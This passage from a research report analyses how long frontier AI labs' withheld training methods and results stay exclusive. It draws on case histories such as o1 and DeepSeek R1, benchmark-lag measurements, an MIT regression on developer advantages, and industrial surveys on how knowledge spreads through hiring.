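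A group at the University of Washington, led by Minkyung Baek and David Baker, used ideas from that outline to design a network called RoseTTAFold. It processed a protein's sequence, the distances between its amino acids and their three-dimensional coordinates together, passing information among the three. The group posted a preprint in mid-June 2021, six and a half months after the announcement. RoseTTAFold's accuracy approached AlphaFold 2's and was well above that of the other entries in the contest. *Science* published the group's paper on 15 July, the same day that *Nature* published DeepMind's, and by then the code for both programs was public.

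A university group with far less computing power than DeepMind had therefore come close without the full method. RoseTTAFold remained less accurate, both because DeepMind had withheld details and because it had greater resources. The case also can't show how long full secrecy would have lasted, because Baek and Baker's group knew DeepMind's result and the outline of its approach from the start.

### GPT-4 and o1

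Nine months after GPT-4's release, *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, reported that Gemini Ultra outperformed every existing model. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, Ultra scored 90.0%, compared with the 86.4% given for GPT-4 in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. But for the 90.0% score, Google had Ultra reason through each question up to 32 times and used the most common answer if enough of the answers agreed. When Ultra was tested as GPT-4 had been, with five worked examples, it scored 83.7%. On a set of hard competition mathematics problems, Ultra solved 32% and GPT-4 30%.

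*An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), an independent study, described Google's reported results as the first to rival OpenAI's. But it tested only the smaller Gemini Pro, which did slightly worse in English than GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model OpenAI had already surpassed. Someone who wants independent evidence might instead date the match to Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found it significantly better than GPT-4 on WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning programming tasks. That would make the lag between closed labs 12 months.

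The first open-weight match was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, after about 16 months, according to Epoch AI's analysis as reported by TIME. The WeirdML results also put the lag at more than a year. The lag was longer by the stricter standard in SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, which averaged four benchmarks, with the best score of each period set to 100. By that standard, the same Llama model had only caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 matched GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, in December 2024, when GPT-4o was seven months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index, on which V3 matched Claude 3 Opus instead, with a lag of 9.8 months.

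The interval from o1 to DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known evidence that a withheld method doesn't stay exclusive for long. *How far behind are open models* sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each one. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and R1 crossed several of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, about 4.3 months later. DeepSeek had offered a preview of R1 in its chat service in November 2024, without releasing the weights, and reported that the preview performed as well as o1-preview on two mathematics tests.

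Even this interval depends on which model it is measured from. OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December 2024, and DeepSeek claimed that R1 performed on a par with it. Measuring from that release shortens the lag to about six and a half weeks. On WeirdML, however, R1 had not fully caught up after four months. R1 is also an extreme case, since *How far behind are open models* found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release and has grown since.

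OpenAI had not published the details of o1's training method, but it had said that it used reinforcement learning on chains of thought, and that o1's results improved both with more training and with more time to think. Other labs therefore knew which approach to try. Whether DeepSeek found its method independently is a separate question.

### Two matches from 2026

The most recent cases look faster still. *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 after 2.2 months, the smallest gap in its data. GLM-5.2, from another Chinese developer, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months.

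A single score can hide how much a model's lag varies between tests. V4 Pro was two months behind on one measure but at least five behind on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that test reasoning about unfamiliar patterns. A US government evaluation gave it 46% on those puzzles. In a discussion below *How far behind are open models*, a reader calculated that a score of 40% would put V4 Pro about five months behind on the thresholds that closed models first crossed in November 2025, and eight or nine months behind on some lower thresholds that no open model had yet reached. One of the paper's authors agreed.

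These matches are also weaker evidence about secret techniques than the earlier ones. GPT-3 and o1 each demonstrated a new way of getting better results, whereas Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 came from a series of frequent releases. A rival could equal their scores through many small improvements without learning any particular secret behind them.

### When should the clock start?

The lags so far leave out any months the developer was ahead before it showed its result. Three of the models have a rough earlier date to count from.

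Buck notes in *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI used part of those seven months for further training and safety tests. Buck counts ten months of secrecy for o1, from the November 2023 news reports about an OpenAI project called Q* to the release of o1-preview. Cottier, of Rethink Priorities, estimates that OpenAI could have published its GPT-3 paper four months sooner.

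| Model | Earlier starting point | First closed match: from release / from earlier point | First open-weight match: from release / from earlier point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Paper could have been ready | 7 / 11 months | 23 / 27 months |
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining | 9 / 16 months | 16 / 23 months |
| o1 | First reports of Q* | 2 / 12 months | 4 / 14 months |

The choice of start date matters most for o1, where using the earlier date raises the open-weight lag from about four months to about 14. It also changes which methods were matched faster, published or withheld. In the count from release, rivals' closed models took seven months to match GPT-3, whose methods were published, and an average of under six months to match GPT-4 and o1, whose methods were withheld. In the count from the earlier dates, they took 11 months for GPT-3 and an average of 14 for the other two.

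None of the three earlier dates marks the discovery. The November 2023 reports show that OpenAI had a promising project, but not that it had a method good enough to produce o1. OpenAI may have made the decisive discovery months later, or had the central idea well before any journalist heard of it. The end of GPT-4's pretraining is a firmer date but probably falls after the discovery, because OpenAI must have settled on its pretraining methods before pretraining began.

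The end of the interval can be just as uncertain. DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020 but didn't publish the paper until a year later. Anyone outside DeepMind who measured the lag in the autumn of 2021 would have missed Gopher and taken the first match from the large models that other companies built from May 2021 onwards, a year after GPT-3. Release dates matter to customers, but measuring how long OpenAI alone knew how to do something requires the dates when OpenAI and the first lab to match it each got the method working.

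### Does hiding the result protect it better?

With both GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI first hid the result, then showed it but withheld the method. As far as anyone outside knows, no rival matched either model during the hidden months, which totaled about 17. After release, the first closed match took about nine months for GPT-4 and two for o1, which is two matches in 11 months, or 0.18 a month. If rivals had worked at the same rate during the hidden months, the chance of no match under the waiting-time model from the start of this report would have been roughly e^(−0.18 × 17), or 5%.

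That suggests rivals moved much faster once they had seen the result, but the calculation overstates the effect of secrecy. People remember GPT-4 and o1 as breakthroughs because nobody else had released anything as good. If Google had released an equally good model while GPT-4 was still hidden, GPT-4 would count as catching up and would not be on the list. A rival may also have matched a hidden result privately, as DeepMind did with GPT-3. Assuming a steady rate also ignores the time a training run takes.

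Cottier's estimate for GPT-3 supports the same conclusion. If OpenAI had published neither the GPT-3 paper nor its earlier paper on scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with model size, data and compute, he thinks another developer would have taken six months to discover either the laws or a model of similar ability. His 90% interval is one to 18 months. Six months is much longer than the weeks he estimates for most of the technical details, but because the two papers contained both results and methods, not all of it can be attributed to hiding a result. He also believes that delaying the GPT-3 paper by four months and the Gopher paper by nine slowed imitation significantly, but he did not estimate by how much.

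The o1 case shows that a lab can keep a result partly secret. Other companies could read about Q* in November 2023, but the reports led to no known match within ten months. A rumour that a project exists is weaker evidence than a model that anyone can test. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about reinforcement learning on chains of thought, which would mean the method stayed secret longer than OpenAI believed.

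Hiding a result for this long has become harder. Buck argues that competition now pushes companies to release models soon after training and testing them, and that OpenAI probably can't hold back a leading model for seven months any more. Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model a month after it began using the model internally, though it did not release the model. Buck expects the pressure to ease again if one company gets far enough ahead, for example because its AI systems speed up its own research.

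Hiding a result probably protects it better than withholding only the method, for as long as the lab is willing to hide it. Each month of hiding adds almost a month to the lead if rivals aren't already close to the same discovery. Once the lab shows the result, the time it gains by keeping the method secret is much harder to see in the dates.

### What disclosure saved GPT-3's imitators

Cottier also tried to estimate directly how much particular disclosures helped. He looked at nine language models, including GPT-3, and interviewed or wrote to about 30 experts. The estimates below date from 2022 and cover models that are small by today's standards.

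| Information | Project | Estimated effect | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published hyperparameters | Any replication of GPT-3 | Saves 8% of total compute cost | 1% to 20% |
| Unpublished training code | GPT-NeoX-20B | Two months' delay | One to six months |
| Unpublished training code | OPT-175B | Two weeks' delay | One to six weeks |
| Lack of suitable data and the code to process it | GPT-NeoX-20B | Four weeks' delay | One to ten weeks |

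Hyperparameters are settings a developer chooses, such as the number of layers and the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each training step. A developer that doesn't know good values has to search for them by training many trial models. 8% of OPT-175B's estimated total cost of $6 million is roughly half a million dollars. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, took its settings for GPT-NeoX-20B from GPT-3's and skipped most of that search. Cottier puts the time saved at one month in his summary but two weeks elsewhere in the same series, so these numbers are rough.

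The same missing code delayed EleutherAI about four times as long as Meta, which had more staff and experience. Cottier thinks publishing such details made no significant difference to the leading labs, because they could already write the code and gather the data themselves. His two-week estimate of Meta's delay is about 2% of the 23 months that OPT-175B took to appear. Most of that time was due to other causes, mainly the price of computing power and the shortage of people who could train such large models.

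These estimates can't reliably be applied to GPT-4 or o1. In all nine of Cottier's cases, the developers published the architecture, training process and hyperparameters. He had no secretive lab to compare them with, so the estimates are his judgements about what would have happened if the developers had withheld these details. They also concern imitators that already knew the basic method and lacked only its settings, code or data. An imitator of o1 had to work out what to reward during training and how to keep the process stable, and Cottier's study doesn't measure how long that takes.

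### Why the comparison can't isolate secrecy

Far more organisations could copy GPT-4 or o1 than could copy GPT-3. Cottier found that in the two years after GPT-3, probably only companies with over $10 million and a focus on machine learning had built comparable models, some of them with academic or state partners. Because the table records only the fastest imitator, having more imitators can shorten the measured lag even if secrecy slows each of them. Suppose four labs are independently trying to copy a method, each with a constant chance of success over time and an average time to success of eight months. The first succeeds after two months on average. If secrecy doubles each lab's average time to 16 months but 16 labs are trying, the first succeeds after one month on average.

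Later imitators also had more money and better chips, and they started sooner. Before GPT-3, Google could have built a similar model but saw no reason to. After ChatGPT's success in late 2022, every large AI company knew that a new OpenAI model might be worth copying. GPT-3 took a long time to match partly because hardly anyone was trying, and publishing the method could not shorten that part of the delay.

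The advances also differed in how hard they were to match. A lab had to pay for a very large pretraining run to match GPT-4. R1 required a further stage of reinforcement learning on a strong existing model, and DeepSeek had finished that model, V3, by December 2024. A method that labs can add to an existing model will spread faster than one that requires training a new model, whether or not either is published. Distillation can also shorten the measured lag.

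The timing of an open-weight match also depends on whether a company wants to give its model away. Several groups could have released a copy of GPT-2 sooner than they did, and DeepMind never released Gopher. GPT-3 went 23 months without an open-weight match, until a company with the skill and money to replicate it also decided to share the weights. DeepSeek shared R1's weights immediately, which reflects its commercial strategy as well as its grasp of the technique.

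The most serious difficulty is that the table contains only results that rivals matched. Outsiders can't list a training technique that only one lab has found, and they may not know it exists. A technique that only makes a model cheaper to train wouldn't show up in its benchmark scores. According to Buck, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text, before DeepMind published them in 2022. If DeepMind hadn't published them, the public might have learned of them much later.

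Leaving out the unmatched secrets can distort an average badly. Imagine that a lab has ten secrets. Rivals match four of them after six months each, and the other six are still safe after two years. Someone who averages the known cases gets six months. If rivals find secrets at a constant rate, the proper estimate is the total time that all ten secrets have been exposed to discovery, divided by the number of matches:

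(4 × 6 + 6 × 24) / 4 = 42 months

Nobody outside the labs can supply the real numbers for this formula.

Most of these problems, including extra imitators, cheaper computing, distillation and missing secrets, make the lags after 2022 look short, so they could hide a real gain from secrecy. The similar averages before and after the labs stopped publishing are therefore weak evidence that secrecy fails. They do rule out the claim that a frontier lab can demonstrate a major new capability, withhold the method, and count on being the only one to have it for several years.

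## How far behind are rivals now, and how much of the gap is secret technique?

In 2026, the best open-weight models were four to ten months behind the best closed ones, depending on the test. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which also keep secrets from each other, were mostly a few weeks to a few months apart. Neither gap directly measures the effect of secrecy. Developers of open-weight models usually have far less hardware, and adjusting for that leaves little or none of their lag to be explained by secret techniques. This adjustment is rough, especially for the closed labs.

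### How Epoch AI measures the lag

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 scored about 126 at its release in March 2023, and GPT-5 scores 150. For each day, Epoch AI takes the highest-scoring open-weight model so far and finds the last date on which the world's best model scored no higher. The lag is the time since that date.

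The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. The model scored 151.60, which is higher than GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, but lower than Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025 and which scored 153.45. Epoch AI counts the lag from the last day that K2.6 would have matched or beaten the best model available. That was 17 November, when GPT-5 was still the best, so K2.6 was about five months behind at release, even though it came out more than eight months after GPT-5. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

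That example compares the scores directly, but Epoch AI's main rule is more lenient because the scores are uncertain. It recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and treats an open-weight model as level with an older leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. By this rule, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Under the stricter rule, which requires a higher score outright, the average was six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months. Four months therefore seems to understate the lag.

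Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was an average gap of 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3. The rise to four months is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because four months is well inside that interval and Epoch AI changed its method between the two estimates, from averaging over levels of ability to averaging over days. The gap also varied widely during the earlier period. DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release. In the summer of 2024 there was no gap, because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was on a par with the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap reopened that September, when OpenAI released o1-mini.

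Epoch AI says the true gap may be larger for two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Closed labs also don't always release their best models, and the index includes only models with enough public results.

### Private tests and hacking tests

Several groups have measured the lag with other tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and a model from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute focused on hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Epoch AI lists its own narrower measurements in *Open-weight models*.

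| Source | Tests | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Combined index | Best on each day | 4, or 6 by the strict rule |
| *How far behind are open models* | Nine public benchmarks | Various | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Eight private benchmarks | Various | 8 to 10 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five subjects, two non-public tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
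| CAISI, July 2026 | Four subjects combined | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated attacks on networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | Best available | 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

V4 Pro's apparent lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, it looked about as capable as models released two months earlier. On the set of benchmarks CAISI had fixed in advance, it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. On CAISI's scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the day before V4 Pro, had roughly thirteen times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

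Easy tests also hide differences. In competition mathematics, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 between 96% and 100%, so there was hardly any room for a gap. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

But private tests can exaggerate the lag. Some testers run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions away from developers, and bugs at those companies can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this by running V4 Pro itself, and checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results. Closed labs may also have an unfair advantage on a few private benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* points out that OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and such access could make closed models look further ahead than they are.

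AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from the six to ten months it had been through most of 2025. It treats its network attacks as weaker evidence than its 70 short tasks because there are fewer of them. It also warned that the result did not predict whether open models would soon match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that had made unusually large jumps. Epoch AI's figure for October is at the long end of AISI's range, which would fit with those jumps being harder to match, but the two groups used different tests.

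The reaction to Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows how far tests can disagree. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages and other user interfaces, in tests by the evaluator Arena. A week later the British and American institutes published UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint study of K3's hacking ability. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. K3 still did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that K3 was six months behind overall, and at least four.

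Mowshowitz added that the lag was fewer months than before but "the months are denser now". Figures from SemiAnalysis support this. By its count, open models took 8.5 months to surpass o1 but only 4.8 months to surpass Claude Opus 4.5, which it treats as the first reliable model for long tasks with tools. Over the same two periods, the average time between frontier labs' releases fell from 120 days to 51, so the lag grew from about two releases to nearly three.

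### Closed labs against one another

Open-weight developers differ from closed labs in money, hardware and strategy. The leading closed labs are more alike, so comparing them with each other avoids some of those differences. The next table uses Epoch AI's scores to show how long each developer took to match or exceed two leading models.

| Leading model | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Meta | First open-weight model |
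|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (150.00), 7 August 2025 | – | 103 days | 182 days | 244 days | 256 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (153.45), 18 November 2025 | 23 days | – | 79 days | 141 days | None by 28 May 2026 |

OpenAI overtook Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.2 (153.72), and Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4.6 (155.28). The catch-up times are approximate. Epoch AI's error range is 150.8 to 161.4 for Gemini 3 Pro, 150.9 to 161.2 for GPT-5.2 and 152.4 to 163.1 for Opus 4.6, so the index can't reliably rank the three. Small score differences can also change a catch-up time by months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.89 in November 2025, 0.11 points below GPT-5. If it had scored 0.11 points higher, Anthropic would have matched GPT-5 in 109 days instead of 182.

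A lab can match a rival quickly without imitating it. If a new training run takes about three months, OpenAI can't have studied Gemini 3 Pro, learned how Google built it, and trained GPT-5.2 in the 23 days between the two releases. It must already have had GPT-5.2 nearly finished. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 155.28 and 155.89, both came out on 5 February 2026, so neither can have been a response to the other's release.

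The labs could be this close because staff moves or parallel research have given them the same knowledge, or because they have different secrets of about equal value. Suppose two labs each have five methods that the other lacks, and each method makes training 1.2 times as efficient. Both labs are then about 2.5 times as efficient as one with none of the ten methods, and with the same hardware their models score the same, even though all ten methods are still secret. A small gap between closed labs therefore shows that no lab has a large net advantage, but not how long any one secret lasts.

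Meta's times are closer to those of the open-weight developers, even though its Muse Spark is a closed model and Meta is among the biggest buyers of AI chips. Hardware alone is unlikely to explain such a long delay. Weaknesses in know-how or organisation probably held Meta back, though the scores can't show whether it lacked particular techniques.

### How much could hardware explain?

The gap between open and closed models disappeared in 2024, when an open-weight developer used as much compute as the leader. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, and that Anthropic used 2.7 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Since then, Chinese companies, which have less hardware, have released most of the leading open-weight models. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

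A shortage of compute can be converted into time. If better methods multiply efficiency by g each year, a developer with R times less compute than an older model used can match it after:

months needed = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g)

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, a figure it labels speculative, and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2.5. The ratio of the two, R, is about 11. If Moonshot had started from OpenAI's methods for GPT-5 and improved them threefold a year, it would have needed 27 months to match GPT-5 with its smaller amount of compute. It would have needed 13 months at a tenfold yearly gain, and seven at the 60-fold gain that MIRI estimated. Moonshot released K2.5 less than six months after GPT-5 came out. K2.5 scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150, a difference well within the error ranges.

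On these numbers, the difference in hardware would predict a larger gap than the one we see. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Nathan Lambert says he is surprised that closed labs' greater compute has not widened their lead. He says open labs have plenty of talent and enough compute, and that the Chinese ones focus slightly more on benchmark scores. He also thinks closed models are more robust and more useful than open models with similar scores. Distillation may be another reason the gap isn't larger, since it makes the gap in capability smaller than the gap in method.

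Mowshowitz's assessment of Kimi K3 supports the same conclusion. He judged it closer to the frontier in post-training, the later stages that shape a model's behaviour, than in pretraining, which takes a great deal of compute. If secret technique were the main obstacle, we might expect the opposite, because so many of the labs' recent advances have come from reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training. But his observation isn't conclusive, because developers can also distil other models much more easily in post-training.

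Among closed labs, models that use more compute don't always score higher. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4, which was released in July 2025 and scored 147.4. A month later, GPT-5 scored higher with roughly an eighth of the compute. Even if both estimates are off by a factor of two, OpenAI seems to have got much more out of each operation. A few such comparisons can't show whether differences like this are typical, or whether one company is consistently better than another.

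### The MIT study

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, approached the problem with statistics on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. All three are at MIT. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult multiple-choice questions, adjusted for lucky guesses. Their regression splits each score into parts:

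ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

Here y is the share of correct answers and C is training compute. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which keeps predicted scores between 0% and 100%. The period effect is the gain that all developers share as methods improve. The developer effect, the "secret sauce" of the title, is a company's constant advantage over small developers. The model effect is whatever the other terms don't explain.

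The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to 69%. Dividing any other effect by β gives the equivalent increase in compute, in powers of ten. Models from the last third of the period have an effect of 0.69 compared with those from the first third, so shared progress had made compute about 7.5 times as productive (10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5).

Developers differed even more. Mertens and colleagues found that small developers needed about 61 times as much compute as Microsoft to reach the same score, but only 2.3 times as much as DeepSeek. Models from the same company also varied, with a 41-fold difference in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles, and a 186-fold difference on a set of hard mathematics problems.

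Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition to measure how much each factor matters across the whole sample. This method adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Compute explained 32% of the variation between models, developers and shared progress together explained about 21%, and the remaining 47% was left as model effects. Among major developers alone, compute explained 45%.

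The study's best-known result, that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, comes from a separate calculation on two models. Compute accounted for 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the top scorer of the first period, and 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the top scorer of the last. The table shows what changed between the two models, in log-odds, along with two other comparisons from the study.

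| Source of change | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek V3 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | +1.5 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.8 or +0.9 |
| Model | −1.3 | −0.7 | About 0 |

GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which accounts for more than the whole improvement. The last column compares small models that barely met a low performance threshold. Nvidia's Minitron 4B did slightly better than Google's Flan-UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute, and the developer's technique contributed as much as shared progress. Mertens and colleagues conclude that secret techniques matter less at the frontier than for making small, cheap models, and that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to compute.

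### How far the study can be trusted

The 80% to 90% figure describes how the best models improved over two years, during which compute grew enormously. The question about secrecy is why one lab is ahead of another at a given time, and the regression can address that too. GPT-4.5 scored 84.6% and DeepSeek V3, released two months earlier, scored 73.2%, a difference of 0.7 in log-odds. By the study's figures, GPT-4.5 used 63 times as much compute. The regression predicts a difference of 1.4 from that alone, so OpenAI's extra compute again more than accounts for the gap.

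Those compute figures are shaky, however. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's compute, and Mertens and colleagues took their number from a website that publishes estimates. Their figure of 10^27.6 operations is about eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. When they left out the 16 models with data from that site, DeepSeek V3 became the top scorer. Compute was still the largest factor, but its contribution fell from about four times that of shared progress to about twice (second column of the table).

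The study also seems to overstate the compute used to train DeepSeek V3. Its figure of 10^25.8 operations matches the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token if all 671 billion of V3's parameters count. But V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 37 billion parameters for each token. Epoch AI's estimate is 3.4 × 10²⁴, about 19 times lower. Overstating the compute would make DeepSeek look less efficient than it was, which may be one reason for its low developer effect.

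The developer effects are least informative about the labs with the most to hide. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, they are not statistically significant. The estimate for OpenAI implies that it was about ten times as efficient as small developers, but the 95% interval, treating β as exact, runs from one-fifth as efficient to about 550 times as efficient. The data are therefore consistent with either a large advantage from secret methods or no advantage. The 61-fold estimate is much more precise, but it compares Microsoft with small developers, many of them non-profits. Microsoft's advantage over DeepSeek is about 26-fold, before any correction for mixture-of-experts models.

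"Secret sauce" is also a loose name for what the regression measures. The developer effect covers anything that makes a company's models consistently better than others trained with the same compute, including good data, skilled engineers, and larger models used as teachers. Some of these advantages may come from public methods. A company that published its whole method but remained the best at applying it would still have a large developer effect.

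The regression mostly misses short-lived secrets, and the leads in question last about six months. Suppose a company finds a method that triples its efficiency, and rivals match it after six months. The data cover 30 months, so if the company releases models at a steady pace, a fifth of them have the advantage. The developer effect averages over all of the company's models and shows a gain of only 3^(6/30), or about 1.25 times. The rest of the gain goes into the model effects, where nobody can distinguish it from luck or specialisation. Once rivals have the method too, the regression counts it as shared progress.

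The 47% of variation that the regression leaves unexplained is therefore important. Mertens and colleagues suggest experiments, fine-tuning choices and specialisation as causes, but also company innovations that change over time. The sample also adds some noise, because most of the models are fine-tuned from one of 211 base models, and many are listed with their base model's token count.

Finally, the study ends in March 2025 and excludes ten reasoning models, including o1, because their scores depend on compute used while answering as well as on training. Reinforcement learning on chains of thought was the most important technique withheld in this period, so the study omits the most likely example of a valuable secret technique. When Mertens and colleagues included these models, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor.

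### Do better methods help the biggest models more?

All these calculations assume that a better method multiplies effective compute by the same factor in small and large training runs. The comparison of transformers with LSTMs in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that the factor depends on the size of the run.

Mertens and colleagues tested for a change of this kind by letting β differ between periods. If newer methods favour large models, extra compute should be worth more in later periods. The estimates of β were higher in later periods, by 0.13 and 0.16 over a base of 0.64, but neither increase was statistically significant. The standard errors (0.17 and 0.19) are larger than the increases, so the test can't rule out a substantial effect.

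Their results for major developers hint at one. They split 122 models at the median amount of compute and ran the regression on each half. By their formula, the coefficients imply that shared progress made compute only 1.7 times as productive for the smaller models, but about 50 times as productive for the larger ones. The contrast is only suggestive, because each half has 61 models and the 1.7 figure is not significantly different from no gain.

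Splitting the models by size also weakens the case that compute explains everything at the frontier. For the larger models, β is 0.47 rather than 0.79. At that value, the 5,000-fold increase in compute between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement in log-odds (1.7 of 2.5 points). Better methods, whether shared or secret, could explain the remaining third.

If methods work better at scale, a lead can't be divided neatly into compute and technique. The transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold in small runs and 26-fold in runs thirty times larger. Suppose a large lab has thirty times as much compute as a small one and is the only one with the transformer. Its advantage is then 30 × 26, or 780-fold, measured by the compute the old architecture would need to match its results. If the small lab learns the secret, its own efficiency rises 6.3 times and the gap shrinks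 to about 124-fold. The remaining gap is still about four times the gap in hardware, even though both labs now have the same architecture.

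## Do employees carry the secrets when they move or talk?

A lab that lacks a rival's technique can hire someone who has used it. Frontier labs often recruit from one another, and California, where most of the American ones are based, does little to stop researchers from immediately joining a competitor. Researchers who switch labs almost certainly take useful knowledge with them, but nobody has measured how much sooner rivals adopt a particular method as a result.

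### Evidence from other industries

In 1985 Edwin Mansfield reported data from 100 American manufacturing firms on how soon technological information reached their rivals. Rivals generally knew of a decision to develop something new within 12 to 18 months, and the details of how a new product or process worked generally leaked out within about a year. These figures don't include the time a rival then needed to build its own version.

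In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed 650 research managers in 130 lines of business. The managers rated various ways of learning about a competitor's technology from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

| Way of learning | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 4.76 | 5.00 |
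| Licensing the technology | 4.58 | 4.62 |
| Taking the product apart | 4.07 | 4.83 |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.07 | 4.07 |
| Hiring the innovator's research staff | 4.02 | 4.08 |
| Reading patents | 3.88 | 4.01 |
| Talking to the innovator's employees | 3.64 | 3.64 |

On average, managers rated hiring about as useful as reading the literature, and conversation slightly less useful. But industries varied widely. In a rough grouping by Levin and colleagues, 43 of the 130 industries rated hiring as the best way to learn about new processes, at 5.1, with conversation second at 4.8. Frontier AI probably resembles those industries, because much of the skill of training a large model is never published or patented.

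The same managers thought secrecy protected new processes (4.31) better than new products (3.57), since a company has to show its products to customers. A lab's training method is a process. Lead time scored higher than secrecy for both processes (5.11) and products (5.41). In 74 of 129 lines of business, the typical estimate was that a competitor could duplicate an ordinary unpatented process within a year. For a major one, the estimate was that short in only 22 lines, and it was one to three years in 84. Rival closed labs first matched GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 in two to nine months, which would make frontier AI one of the faster industries, though those lags measure only the quickest imitator.

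Secrecy seems to have become more important since then. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey of 1,478 industrial research labs. Managers said secrecy had effectively protected just over half of their product innovations in the previous three years, and lead time about the same share. For processes, secrecy was the most effective protection. Among 33 industries compared with the earlier survey, secrecy ranked in the top two protections for new products in none in 1983 and in 24 in 1994. Cohen and colleagues could not explain the change.

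These findings are compatible with Mansfield's. A company can profit from a secret that lasts only a year if it earns most of its return in that year. However, both surveys record managers' opinions, and neither included a question about how many months secrecy had added.

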